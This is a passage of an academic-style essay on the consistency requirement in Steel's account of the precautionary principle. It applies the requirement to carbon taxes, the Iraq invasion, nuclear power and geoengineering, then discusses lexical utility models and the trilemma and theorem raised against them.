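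It seems best to ask two separate questions. The consistency test should count only the harms a remedy adds, because the test is meant to answer the paralysis objection, which is about harms that precautions cause. The regulator should then ask whether the remedy meets the safety target or, if nothing can, whether it gets as close as any remedy that passes the consistency test. The regulator should use efficiency to choose only among remedies that do well enough on this second question. Separating the questions also makes a remedy easier to repair, because an added harm usually calls for a gentler design and an unprevented harm for a stronger one. This approach adds a condition of effectiveness that goes beyond Steel's definition of consistency.

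### Steps 5 and 6: the verdicts on the two taxes

The immediate tax fails under the plausible-mechanism version. Farms depend on diesel and on fertilizer made from natural gas, and trucks and ships burn oil to carry food to cities. If these fuels became unaffordable within months, harvests and deliveries would fall before anyone could build replacements, and many millions of people in countries that import food could go hungry. The main links have precedents. In 2022, for example, high gas prices led European fertilizer plants to cut production. The regulator accepted evidence of roughly this kind against emissions, so it has to accept it against the tax.

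This failure calls for redesigning the tax rather than choosing a new knowledge condition. The famine depends on how quickly the tax takes effect, because farmers cannot replace their machinery in a year but can over a few decades. The nuclear-war story, by contrast, could be told about any tax. A regulator should generally redesign a remedy when the harm comes from one of its features, and return to step 2 when the same objection would apply to every remedy.

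The gradual tax avoids the problem by spreading the loss over time. A loss of 3.5 percent spread evenly over the 35 years from 2015, when Steel's book came out, to 2050 would lower annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points, and a loss of 1 percent would lower it by about 0.03. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, even the larger loss would delay the world in reaching its 2050 income by less than two years. A 3.5 percent loss in a single year would be somewhat worse than the global recession of 2020, and the immediate tax would surely cost much more, because firms would have no time to adjust.

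Phasing in the tax also weakens the story in which it causes an economic crisis that leads to nuclear war. The steps from crisis to war are not absurd, since the Depression of the 1930s helped bring Hitler to power. But the step from tax to crisis is weak, because losing a tenth of a percentage point of growth would not amount to a depression, and Steel finds little basis for the idea that a carbon tax would cause economic catastrophe. Nuclear war is still a possible result of the tax, but no plausible mechanism leads from one to the other.

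| Knowledge condition | Untaxed emissions | Immediate tax | Gradual tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | Trigger the version | Triggers it | Triggers it | No remedy passes |
| Plausible mechanism | Trigger the version | Triggers it | Does not trigger it | The gradual tax passes |
| Full certainty | Do not trigger it | Does not trigger it | Does not trigger it | The version prescribes nothing |

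In the last row, the regulator has raised the standard to full certainty. Nobody can have that certainty about a catastrophe decades ahead, so neither tax triggers this version of the principle. But emissions no longer trigger it either, which leaves nothing for a tax to remedy. Steel's procedure stops before this point, because the plausible-mechanism version already works.

The cost of the tax is scientifically uncertain. According to Boyer, Steel defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model whose predictive validity for the task is empirically well confirmed, and nobody has checked an economic model against decades of steeply rising carbon taxes worldwide. But this uncertainty alone doesn't make the tax fail the test. A critic has to explain how the tax would lead to catastrophe, meaning severe harm to many millions of people. The same rule applies to people who reject climate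 policy merely because climate models are uncertain.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Precautionary Petard*, a polemic from an American free-market advocacy group, does offer a mechanism. Like Sunstein, it links cost to mortality, with one statistical death for every $5 million to $10 million of lost output. World output is now more than $100 trillion a year. A loss of 1 to 3.5 percent of $100 trillion is $1 trillion to $3.5 trillion, which at these rates means 100,000 to 700,000 deaths a year. Over a decade or two, the upper figure would be many millions.

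The institute weakens its case by asking how anyone can be sure that climate policy won't cause the death of even one child. The test must apply the same conditions to the threat and the remedy, but this question replaces many millions of victims with one, and a plausible mechanism with a lack of certainty. The estimate of deaths per dollar is a much better argument because it can meet the original conditions, and it is probably the strongest reason to doubt that the gradual tax passes.

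One reply is that the same rate should apply to climate damage. Sunstein's figure of $5 trillion a year would then imply 500,000 to a million deaths annually, in addition to those from malaria. This is a fair objection to anyone who applies the rate only to the tax, but the tax can still fail the test even if climate change is the greater harm. At most, the reply leaves room for a harm condition set between the two death tolls, which are not far apart.

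A more promising objection is that a single rate may not make sense for the whole world. Losing $1,000 will hardly ever kill anyone in a rich household, but it could easily kill someone in a very poor one. The number of deaths therefore depends heavily on who pays, and a government could change that by returning the revenue in equal payments to every resident. Poor people usually burn less fuel than rich people, so many of them would receive more than they paid. A gradual tax with these payments passes the test more comfortably than Steel's cost figures alone suggest. However, some governments would struggle to deliver the money, and payments within each country don't help poor countries that lose export income.

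During the phase-in, people emit more carbon dioxide than they would under the full tax. This is an unprevented harm, so it doesn't make the tax inconsistent, but it could make the tax ineffective if the schedule is so slow that the world misses the safety target. The regulator should therefore look for the fastest schedule that doesn't create a plausible risk of famine or another catastrophe.

Later governments also have to keep to the schedule. Steel discusses policies like this as sequential plans, which are carried out in stages over a long period, and Munthe reports that people making such plans have to consider whether future generations will be willing to continue them. A parliament can publish a tax rate for 2045 but cannot make its successors charge it. If they freeze the rate after five years, the world may be left with something close to the token tax, which passes the consistency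 test but does almost nothing about climate change. Boyer asks at the start of the review whether a modest carbon tax is a good solution to climate change, and passing the consistency test is not enough to show that it is.

### The 2003 invasion of Iraq

The same steps apply to Steel's example of preemptive war, the American invasion of Iraq. Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" in its response. Wagner (2015), in *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*, says this One Percent Doctrine inspired a war and many comparisons to the precautionary principle. He thinks the doctrine is wrong because 1 percent isn't certainty.

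Suppose the safety target is that no attack or policy should kill 100,000 people, and a 1 percent chance is enough to meet the knowledge condition. The remedy is a full invasion, the overthrow of the government and an occupation of uncertain length. Its possible harms include deaths in the fighting, a civil war after the state collapses, and the loss of weapons to whoever reaches them first. In early 2003 it would have been very hard to argue that the chance of these harms killing 100,000 people was below 1 percent. Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s had killed hundreds of thousands. Anyone who treats a 1 percent chance of an Iraqi attack as a certainty must also treat a 1 percent chance of a disastrous invasion as a certainty.

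A stricter knowledge condition doesn't help. The evidence that Iraq had dangerous weapons and would use them against the United States was mostly indirect, and searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. The evidence that large wars can kill very many people was overwhelming. As the standard rises, the case against Iraq therefore fails before the case against the invasion does.

A defender of the invasion would probably do best to raise the harm condition instead. If only a nuclear explosion in a city meets the condition, ordinary war deaths don't count, however many there are. But if Iraq already had a nuclear weapon, the invasion could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent, because a government about to fall would have little to lose by using the weapon or giving it to terrorists. If Iraq was still years away from a weapon, the invasion was safer in this respect, but there was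 also more time to try something else.

United Nations inspectors were working in Iraq until shortly before the invasion, and continuing their inspections would have easily passed the consistency test. Supporters of the war could answer that inspections might have missed a hidden weapons program. That objection is about whether inspections would have been effective at preventing harm, and it doesn't make the invasion consistent.

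Trying a few versions of the principle suggests that none can consistently recommend the invasion, but it can't prove this, because there are always other combinations of harm and evidence to try. Boyer raises a different concern, that Steel's historical case for precaution covers environmental and health policy and doesn't support extending the principle to preemptive war. Steel is only denying that the principle supports such a war, and for that he needs the consistency requirement but not the historical case. Boyer's concern would be a serious problem if Steel were recommending a war as a precaution.

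## How a remedy can pass too easily

It is hard to write a version of the precautionary principle that the invasion of Iraq would pass. It is much easier for most remedies, because the regulator who runs the consistency test also writes the harm condition, picks the knowledge condition, judges the evidence and describes the remedy. Each of these choices can let a remedy pass whether or not it is safe. This can happen without dishonesty, since people who already think a remedy is sensible tend to judge its side effects unlikely.

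Sunstein remarks that a ban on nuclear power would probably mean more coal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government wants to close its nuclear reactors because the worst credible accident would kill 5,000 people. Coal plants would replace the electricity for ten years, and their smoke would kill about 600 people a year, or 6,000 in all. A version of the precautionary principle that covers anything that might kill 1,000 people counts against both keeping the reactors and closing them, so a government set on closure needs a different version.

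### Drawing the harm condition around the remedy

The government could define the harm condition as a single accident that kills at least 1,000 people. The reactors still meet this condition, but coal smoke doesn't, because it kills people a few at a time. Closing the reactors therefore passes the consistency test, although it would kill more people than the worst accident would.

A remedy may be passing too easily if the harm condition includes a feature that separates the threat from the remedy's side effects but has little to do with how bad either is. A supporter of closure might answer that a single accident is worse because it also empties towns and leaves land unusable. That may be right, but then displacement and lost land belong in the harm condition, and the government has to ask how many villages the coal mines would displace.

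Vague terms make this kind of adjustment easy. Manson complains that nobody has explained how to compare health and economic catastrophes, and the complaint applies to Steel's own treatment of the carbon tax. Steel judges climate change by how many people it could severely harm, but the tax by its cost as a share of world output. He is probably right about the tax, but a regulator who measures the threat and the remedy in different units could pass almost any expensive remedy.

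"Irreversible" has the same problem. Manson points out that Steel uses the word for damage that takes a long time to repair, and asks how long is too long. Suppose a polluted aquifer would need 60 years to recover, and a town that lost its only factory would need 40. Closing the factory to protect the aquifer passes the consistency test if "irreversible" means more than 50 years, because only the damage to the aquifer counts, but fails if it means more than 30, because the damage to the town counts too.

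Replying that illness and poverty are incomparable would make the test impossible to apply, because it requires judging whether the remedy's side effects are at least as bad as the harm condition. Nor would this reply answer the principle's other critics, since *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends Peterson's separate proof of incoherence to such cases.

People also disagree about how bad a given harm is. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, imagine a building project in Alaska that threatens a species of salmon. An environmental regulator considers the extinction severe and the construction company doesn't. They also mention a 2012 case from Texas, where the discovery of a spider thought to be extinct delayed a $15 million highway project for several weeks. Carter and Peterson reject the rule that a harm is severe if it is severe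 for anyone as far too sensitive, because almost any damage is severe for someone. Under that rule, hardly any precaution would pass the consistency test, since the builder's losses would count as severe too. But if the regulator consults only the people who care about the spider, precautions will pass too easily.

To guard against all this, Steel has the regulator fix the safety target before examining any remedies. This helps if the regulator has no remedy in mind, but governments often do. An official who wants to close the reactors can write "no major nuclear accident" as the target on the first day. Taking the target from earlier decisions would be safer. If the government's rules for dams and chemical plants count all deaths alike, it needs a good reason to count them differently for reactors.

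Even an honestly chosen target creates a sharp cutoff. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, a remedy that might kill 990 people passes and one that might kill 1,010 fails. The OECD analyzes precaution as a "continuous variable", and a regulator can reflect this by reporting how far the threshold would have to move to change the verdict, since a pass that a small move would reverse is weak.

### Choosing among consistent versions

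Suppose the government rejects coal as a remedy and considers two others. It could upgrade the reactors for $5 billion, so that no credible accident would kill as many as 1,000 people. Or it could close them and import gas for $3 billion, but the gas would come from a hostile neighbor that might cut off the supply in midwinter. Even at Sunstein's most pessimistic rate of one death for every $7 million, the cost of the upgrade would lead to about 710 deaths and the cost of the gas to about 430, both fewer than 1,000.

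Suppose a gas cutoff could kill more than 1,000 people by a plausible mechanism, but has no precedent for doing so. Reactor accidents have a precedent, since many estimates put the eventual deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the thousands. If the knowledge condition is a plausible mechanism, the gas plan fails and the upgrade passes. If it is a documented precedent, both pass, and efficiency favors the gas plan because it is cheaper. Both versions of the principle are consistent and have the same harm condition, so the choice of knowledge condition determines whether all the reactors keep running or all close.

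Munthe has this kind of case in mind when he objects that consistent versions can differ greatly in the "price of precaution" they set. He thinks an ethics of risk has to settle how demanding each condition should be, and that Steel can't get a usable decision rule without the ethical inquiry he tries to avoid. (This is separate from his complaint that consistency tests remedies rather than versions.)

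Steel can answer part of this objection. His procedure requires the least demanding knowledge condition under which some remedy passes. Here that is a plausible mechanism, because the upgrade passes under it. The government therefore can't raise the standard to a documented precedent just to let the gas plan through. More generally, let E(*m*) again be the strength of the evidence that remedy *m* would cause the harm. If the regulator ranks the possible knowledge conditions from least to most demanding, the procedure selects

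the lowest K that is greater than the smallest E(*m*).

The safest remedy therefore determines the knowledge condition for all the others. A higher knowledge condition is a sign that someone chose it to suit a riskier remedy.

However, the rule needs a restriction. Suppose the government also considers mailing a leaflet about emergency procedures to everyone who lives near a reactor. Like the token carbon tax, the leaflet would achieve almost nothing. But it is so harmless that it might pass under a very low standard that the upgrade fails. The procedure would then select this low standard, and the leaflet would be the only remedy left. To prevent this, the regulator should let only effective remedies set the knowledge condition.

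The result also depends on how finely the regulator divides the scale of evidence. With only three or four levels, several remedies may pass together, and the regulator then chooses among them by cost. With a very fine scale, only the safest remedy passes and cost hardly matters. Steel's procedure doesn't specify how many levels to use, so a regulator who wants a cheap remedy has a reason to prefer a coarse scale.

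Boyer calls the uniqueness theorem in the appendix to Steel's book important. The procedure on its own already guarantees a simple kind of uniqueness when the harm condition and the list of effective remedies are fixed and a finite list of knowledge conditions is ranked with no ties. If at least one knowledge condition lets some remedy pass, exactly one of those that do is the least demanding, because no two are tied.

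This simple result doesn't answer Munthe, because it takes the harm condition as given, and he wants to know how to choose that too. Ranking knowledge conditions by how demanding they are is also a strong assumption. Carter and Peterson compare two activities that threaten a species. People know for certain that the first has a 30 percent chance of causing extinction, and they have a weakly justified belief that the second has an 80 percent chance. It isn't obvious which activity has the stronger evidence against it. If two knowledge conditions differ in this way, neither may be less demanding than the other, and the procedure can leave the regulator with two versions.

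### Asking for more evidence about the remedy

A government planning to replace its reactors with coal could dismiss deaths from coal smoke as unproven, because epidemiologists can estimate how many people the smoke kills but usually can't say which people. The same government could accept a computer model of an accident that has never happened at any of its reactors. An objection to the evidence about the remedy is a warning sign if it would count equally against the evidence about the threat.

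Carter and Peterson's two activities suggest a subtler form of the same mistake. An official who wants to restrict the second activity can quote the 80 percent chance of harm without mentioning that the evidence for it is weak. If the remedy has a well-established 30 percent chance of causing the same harm, the official can call this "only 30 percent". Both statements are accurate, but the official has judged the threat by its stated probability alone and ignored how good the evidence is for either figure.

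The evidence about a remedy may also be thin because nobody has looked for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Arcuri's point that companies have an incentive to study their products if they must show that they are safe, but may deliberately avoid studying them if the law presumes safety. The same is true of remedies. If reactor operators must pay for accident studies and nobody has to study the gas supply, there will be much more evidence against the reactors, whichever is more dangerous. This is probably the easiest way for a bad remedy to pass, because it can happen even when everyone judges the existing evidence fairly. A regulator should therefore look for the remedy's harms with comparable effort, within a fixed period so that the search doesn't become an excuse for delay.

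In a related charge, Manson says that Steel's theory as a whole counts the threat two or three times. Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists assess hazards, which methods governments use and which version of the principle regulators apply. In Manson's example, scientists who work in a precautionary way are more likely to report that genetically modified crops may be harmful. A government committed to precaution then tells its regulators to use some version of the principle, and they apply a version made for these crops to a report that was already cautious.

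Toxicology shows how this can happen. To estimate an acceptable dose for people, scientists often divide a dose that seemed acceptable in animals by an uncertainty factor, usually 100. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5. Suppose farm workers receive 1 milligram per kilogram. That is twice the limit but only a fiftieth of the dose animals tolerated. A regulator who treats the excess as evidence of harm, and then bans the pesticide under a rule that requires only slight evidence, has allowed for the same uncertainty twice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing such defaults with judgments about what a substance is really like.

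Double counting matters most to the consistency test when it affects only one side. If the regulator applies the factor of 100 to both the pesticide and its substitute, the comparison may still be fair. But economists don't customarily apply a similar safety factor to the estimated cost of a ban. Manson's charge is therefore strongest where the threat is to health and the remedy's harms are economic, a very common combination.

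Steel can reply that he allows values to influence how much evidence is enough but never to override the pursuit of truth. His reason is that accepting or rejecting a hypothesis always involves judging how bad it would be to be wrong. This seems right, and it also supports equal treatment, because wrongly accepting that a remedy is harmless can kill people too. Steel himself criticizes risk trade-off analysis, the study of how reducing one risk increases others, for including only the bad side effects of regulation. Manson replies that the fault lies with the method's users, not the method. Either way, Steel's complaint assumes that a fair method would include both good and bad side effects.

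A regulator may sometimes have a good reason to require more evidence of a remedy's harms than of the harm it is meant to prevent. Many people think that the worse a possible harm is, the less evidence should be needed before acting. On this view, a gas cutoff that might kill 50 people requires more evidence than a reactor accident that might kill 5,000. This difference is legitimate if it depends only on severity, in which case a gas cutoff that might kill 5,000 should require no more evidence than the accident.

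### Describing the remedy too narrowly

A policy described only as "close the reactors" leaves out where the replacement electricity will come from. If the government treats the switch to coal as a separate decision by the power companies, closure described this way has hardly any side effects and easily passes. In his reply to Sandin, Steel objects to keeping a remedy's harms "off screen" like this. A remedy may be passing too easily if its description omits what people will predictably do in response.

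A government can also divide a remedy into parts. Closing all ten reactors leads to 6,000 deaths from coal smoke, so closing one leads to about 600. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, each closure passes if tested separately, even though the whole program fails. Steel's notion of a sequential plan suggests that if the ten closures are stages of one plan, the regulator should test the whole plan.

The threat and the remedy must also be assessed at the same scale. No single power station will cause catastrophic warming, so regulators add up emissions from all over the world to identify a catastrophic threat. That is reasonable, but they then also have to add up the effects of restricting all those emissions. It would be unfair to compare the total damage from fossil fuels with the cost of closing one coal plant.

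This could go too far, since a large policy might eventually lead to almost anything. The knowledge condition sets a limit. An effect belongs in the test if the evidence that the remedy would lead to it is as good as the evidence the regulator requires for the threat.

### What Steel's historical argument can add

Steel could reply that these worries are exaggerated because, according to his historical argument, seriously harmful overregulation has been rare. He presents precaution as a corrective that moves policy "toward greater balance". If he is right, a regulator who has slightly underestimated a remedy's harms will usually do less damage than one who delays.

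However, Steel's claim is about regulation that was both unnecessary and seriously harmful. A regulation can be necessary and still have terrible side effects. If the reactors were dangerous, closing them would not count as unnecessary regulation, even if coal smoke killed 6,000 people. Yet the consistency test should catch this sort of remedy, so the history may make such remedies look rarer than they are.

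Munthe has different doubts about the argument. He thinks it is very uncertain whether applying the precautionary principle would have improved past decisions, and that Steel fails to show any historical error worth correcting. The second doubt seems too strong, given cases like asbestos. The first is harder to answer, because showing that governments waited too long doesn't show that this particular rule would have made them choose better.

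The history also covers less than Steel needs. Boyer compares what it supports with how Steel uses the principle:

| | What the history supports | What Steel also allows or discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophes | Other harm conditions |
| Evidence | A plausible mechanism | Other standards of evidence |
| Subject | Human health and the environment | Preemptive war |
| Decision | Public policy | One person's choice to ride a motorcycle without a helmet |

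Boyer thinks similar histories could fill some of these gaps. Economic policy might have its own record of harmful delay, and a driver who knows they usually overestimate their skill has a personal record that justifies extra caution. But extending the argument to lesser harms or weaker evidence requires value judgments, and if the principle applies too widely, its demands may become overwhelming.

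A regulator can still use the history as evidence about remedies that resemble the ones in it. A good record for bans on single chemicals is some reason to expect that the next such ban will be safe. It is a much weaker reason to expect that a plan to replace a country's electricity supply will be safe. In either case, the regulator should count the record as evidence about the remedy's harms, but the record doesn't justify holding those harms to a different standard.

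### Checks on a pass

A regulator can check a pass in six ways:

1. Write the harm condition without mentioning the threat or its source, and see whether it gives acceptable results in an earlier decision.
2. Move the harm and knowledge conditions slightly, and report whether the verdict changes.
3. Look for another effective remedy that passes under a less demanding knowledge condition.
4. Find out who has looked for the remedy's harms, and how hard.
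5. Describe the remedy on the same scale as the threat, including how people will respond to it.
6. Swap the threat and the remedy, and see whether the same standard still seems right.

The last check swaps the roles of coal and nuclear power. In this version, a country already burns coal and someone proposes to build reactors instead, so coal is the suspect activity. A government that let the closure plan pass by counting only single accidents has to say that smoke expected to kill 6,000 people is no reason for precaution. If it won't say that, it should withdraw the pass. The swap won't persuade someone who sincerely believes that only single accidents matter, but it makes them defend that belief openly.

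The upgrade does better. Suppose the reactors already had the improvements and someone proposed removing them to avoid spending another $5 billion when the next overhaul falls due. The government would have to say that keeping them poses no catastrophic threat and that removing them does, and it could comfortably say both.

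## When the threat and the remedy could both be catastrophic

The reactor upgrade passes because its side effects are much milder than the accident it prevents. Other precautions could have catastrophic side effects. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, is one example, and slowing AI research may be another. Suppose governments have cut emissions as far as they are willing to, but severe harm to many millions of people from warming is still plausible. Spraying would reduce that danger, but it could also weaken the monsoons that water much of Asia's farmland. And if a war grounded the aircraft, decades of suppressed warming would return within a few years. Scientists can describe a mechanism for each of these harms, so both spraying and not spraying trigger the plausible-mechanism version of the precautionary principle.

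That version therefore rules out both spraying and not spraying. A government in this position can make the knowledge condition stricter, redesign the remedy, or compare the two risks directly.

Raising the knowledge condition helps only if the evidence against warming is stronger than the evidence against spraying. Suppose the government requires a documented precedent. Spraying has a precedent of sorts, because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put millions of tons of sulfur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, and rainfall over land declined the next year. If the government decides the eruption doesn't count, spraying may pass, but it would then have to ignore every catastrophe that has a plausible mechanism but no precedent. The sudden return of suppressed warming is one of these, and may be the plan's worst danger.

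Redesigning worked for the carbon tax, and backup aircraft would make spraying safer too. But cooling the planet inevitably changes the weather, so any program large enough to work carries some of the danger. If a government keeps shrinking the program until it passes the consistency test, it may end up with a trial too small to cool the planet.

Comparing the risks means giving up the requirement that a precaution have no plausible catastrophic outcomes. It also requires judging which catastrophe is more likely, though not necessarily in numbers. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, imagines a decision-maker who can't quantify the dangers of geoengineering but judges that it would reduce the danger from warming by more than it would increase the danger of something unforeseen.

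### Ranking the options by lexical utility

In 2021 the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a rule for making this comparison: choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. Decision theorists call such a ranking lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

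Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets the model out with two utility functions. For any outcome *o*,

- u₁(*o*) is −1 if *o* is catastrophic, and 0 if it isn't;
- u₂(*o*) measures the ordinary costs and benefits of *o*.

The expected value of each function for a policy A is its average over the possible states of the world, weighted by how probable each state is if the government chooses A:

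EUⱼ(A) = Σᵢ p(sᵢ | A) × uⱼ(A & sᵢ), where j is 1 or 2.

Policy B ranks above policy A if

EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

Since u₁ is −1 in a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, EU₁ is simply the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign in front.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting without spraying has a 3 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A *full program* of spraying, with a complete backup fleet in every region, would cost $2 trillion. It would cut the risk from warming to 1 percent but add a 1 percent risk of its own, for a total of about 2 percent. A *shared program*, with one backup fleet for all the participating countries, would have the same total risk and cost $0.5 trillion.

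| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | EU₁ | Ordinary cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared program | 2% | −0.02 | $0.5 trillion | 1 |
| Full program | 2% | −0.02 | $2 trillion | 2 |
| Waiting | 3% | −0.03 | None | 3 |

The two programs carry the same risk of catastrophe, so the cheaper one ranks higher. The full program still ranks above waiting, and would even if it cost $20 trillion or lowered the risk only to 2.99 percent. A standard expected-utility calculation would instead assign the catastrophe a finite cost. Reducing its probability by one percentage point is then worth $2 trillion only if the catastrophe would cost more than $200 trillion, nearly two years of world output. If it would cost less, waiting ranks above the full program.

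A single utility function that gives catastrophes a value of minus infinity cannot rank options that all risk catastrophe, as Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose a doctor can choose among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing the patient. If death counts as infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. The same would be true of spraying and waiting. Using two utility functions avoids this problem because the probabilities still affect the choice.

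The model satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. Most people seem to accept this in daily life. In another of Smith's examples, someone drives to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, although the drive could end in a fatal accident. Bartha and DesRoches deny continuity only for catastrophes. If none of the options could end in a catastrophe, their rule is the same as maximizing expected utility.

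Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, report that Bartha and DesRoches find several problems in Steel's account and regret that it isn't quantitative. Their own model can use exact probabilities but doesn't always need them. In some of their examples, the recommendation depends only on whether the probability of catastrophe is above zero. In the geoengineering case, the government needs to know that waiting is riskier than spraying, but not the exact figures of 3 and 2 percent.

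### Several catastrophes at once

The simple model scores every catastrophe as −1. It therefore ranks a policy with a 2 percent chance of killing a billion people above one with a 3 percent chance of killing ten million, if both outcomes count as catastrophic. This is a serious defect in two-sided cases, where the threat and the remedy may endanger very different numbers of people.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne allow for more than two levels, so that a government can rank kinds of catastrophe and avoid the worst kind first. They designed this for moral conflicts. For example, one person may think detaining a suspect without a conviction is a catastrophe nothing could justify, while another thinks it acceptable if it might prevent a terrorist attack. The extra levels would also separate a billion deaths from ten million. But each level has absolute priority over those below it, so the slightest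 increase in the risk of a billion deaths would outweigh any reduction in the risk of ten million deaths.

Governments also have to divide money among threats, and critics have long complained that the precautionary principle offers no guidance on how to do this. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), Steel and Bartha address this complaint by proving which distributions of resources maximize lexical utility when there are several catastrophic risks, under different assumptions. The results depend partly on whether a second catastrophe would make things worse. According to Stefánsson, if several equally bad catastrophes could all happen, their model minimizes the expected number of them. If a catastrophe is "terminal", meaning that nothing afterward makes a difference, the model minimizes the probability that one occurs.

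Minimizing the expected number of catastrophes and minimizing the chance of at least one can lead to different choices. Suppose two independent threats each have a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and every $1 billion spent on either lowers its risk by one percentage point. A government with $10 billion can split the money evenly, which leaves two risks of 10 percent, or spend it all on one threat, which leaves risks of 5 and 15 percent. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 either way, so a government minimizing that number can choose the option with lower ordinary costs. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent with the even split and 19.25 percent if all the money goes to one threat. If the catastrophes are terminal, the government has to split the money evenly, even if doing so has much higher ordinary costs.

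Steel and Bartha also argue that their model can recommend balancing disaster prevention against other concerns, even though it puts avoiding catastrophe first. It could do so if further spending on prevention stopped lowering the risk, or if neglecting schools and hospitals made a country more likely to collapse.

### Whether the consistency requirement is still needed

Bartha and DesRoches write that their model "does not need an independently postulated PP" (precautionary principle). In the model, precaution follows from maximizing expected utility once catastrophes have their own utility function. If regulators don't need the principle, they seem not to need a requirement about how to apply its versions either. The model also answers the paralysis objection without that requirement, because any ranking of a finite list of policies has at least one at the top.

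Steel's procedure gives the same result as the lexical rule if a regulator measures evidence by the probability of catastrophe and makes the scale as fine as possible. Only the remedies with the lowest probability of catastrophe then pass the consistency test, and the regulator chooses the cheapest of them to satisfy the efficiency requirement.

The two approaches do count harms differently. The probabilities in the lexical rule cover every way that a policy could end in catastrophe, including through any warming it fails to prevent. A carbon tax of one dollar a ton would therefore rank barely above no tax, and far below a tax that worked. The regulator using this rule doesn't need the separate condition of effectiveness that the consistency test includes.

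A regulator who can tell which policy is least likely to end in catastrophe, and who is willing to put minimizing that risk above everything else, gains nothing by adding the consistency requirement. Many regulators aren't in this position. A law may require an agency to restrict any activity with a plausible route to catastrophe, without requiring it to rank policies. The agency then needs to know when that same rule counts against its remedy.

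A threshold also lets a government stop reducing the risk of catastrophe once it is low enough. If remedies with a 0.5 and a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe both fall below the threshold, the government can choose the cheaper one, whereas the lexical model always requires the safer one. The lexical model is also vulnerable to a harm condition designed to suit a remedy. If only single accidents count as catastrophic, u₁ is 0 for coal smoke however many people it kills. The checks on whether a remedy should pass the consistency test are therefore just as useful for the lexical model.

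### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could ever outweigh any chance of a catastrophe. His main argument, though, is about the boundary the lexical model draws between catastrophes and everything else. He argues that anyone who uses the model must let tiny differences have extreme consequences, permit choices that go in a circle, or sometimes forbid every option.

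His example is a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic. Suppose it counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that there would be at most 9,999 without a lockdown, and its economists say that avoiding a lockdown would save many billions of dollars. The government is about to decide against a lockdown when another expert arrives and predicts 10,000 patients. He is known for being contrary, and everyone trusts the others more, but there is some chance that he is right. Under the lexical rule, no economic gain can now justify staying open, so one extra patient, predicted by the least reliable expert, reverses the decision.

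Someone might reply that the last patient does make a great difference, because with only 9,999 hospital beds, doctors would have to start choosing whom to treat. Stefánsson answers that only one person would go without a bed. Each patient would therefore have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing treatment, which hardly justifies treating the two outcomes so differently.

Making the boundary vague doesn't solve the problem, because the rule can then rank policies in a circle. Perhaps 5,000 patients is clearly not a catastrophe and 50,000 clearly is, but no single patient turns one into the other. There could then be a series of policies, each of which leads to one more patient than the last and enough extra income to make up for it. Each policy is better than the one before, but the final policy leads to 50,000 patients, so the rule ranks the first above it. The government should therefore move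 from each policy to the next, and then from the final policy back to the first.

One might try to stop the circle by saying that at some step in the middle, it is indeterminate whether the next policy is better. If the government may then choose either policy, it can still go around the circle. If it may choose neither, it is paralyzed, because it has to choose one of them. Both results are awkward for Bartha and DesRoches's model, which they offered as a coherent rule that avoids Sunstein's paralysis objection.

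The best reply is practical. Steel and Bartha describe the lexical model as a "sufficiently good approximation" that will probably work better than one that requires precise probabilities. Real forecasts aren't precise enough to distinguish 9,999 patients from 10,000, and no government chooses among 45,000 policies that differ by one patient each. Stefánsson largely accepts this and calls his objection theoretical.

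The reply is convincing when there are only a few options and their risks clearly differ, as with a 3 percent and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. It is weaker when the choice depends on a doubtful estimate. Before the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler and a few others warned that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They were almost certainly wrong, but Stefánsson thinks nobody could justifiably be 100 percent certain of that. Extinction has no vague boundary, so the difficulty here is the probability. If running the collider was even slightly riskier than not running it, the lexical rule would have forbidden the experiment whatever its benefits.

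Defenders could point out that humanity might also go extinct without the collider, but then the decision depends on which option has the lower chance of extinction, and the difference may be far too small for anyone to estimate. They could also add a *de minimis* threshold, a probability below which governments may ignore a risk. But if one more dissenting professor raised the probability just above the threshold, the experiment would become unacceptable again, and a vague threshold brings back circles or paralysis. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. Stefánsson thinks an earlier version of this proposal has the same problem, because it also relies on a precise line.

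### Peterson's theorem

The decision theorist Martin Peterson had argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. He proved two theorems, of which the second is the stronger. It shows that nobody can consistently accept all four of these conditions:

1. *Precaution*: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, prefer the other, provided the catastrophes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
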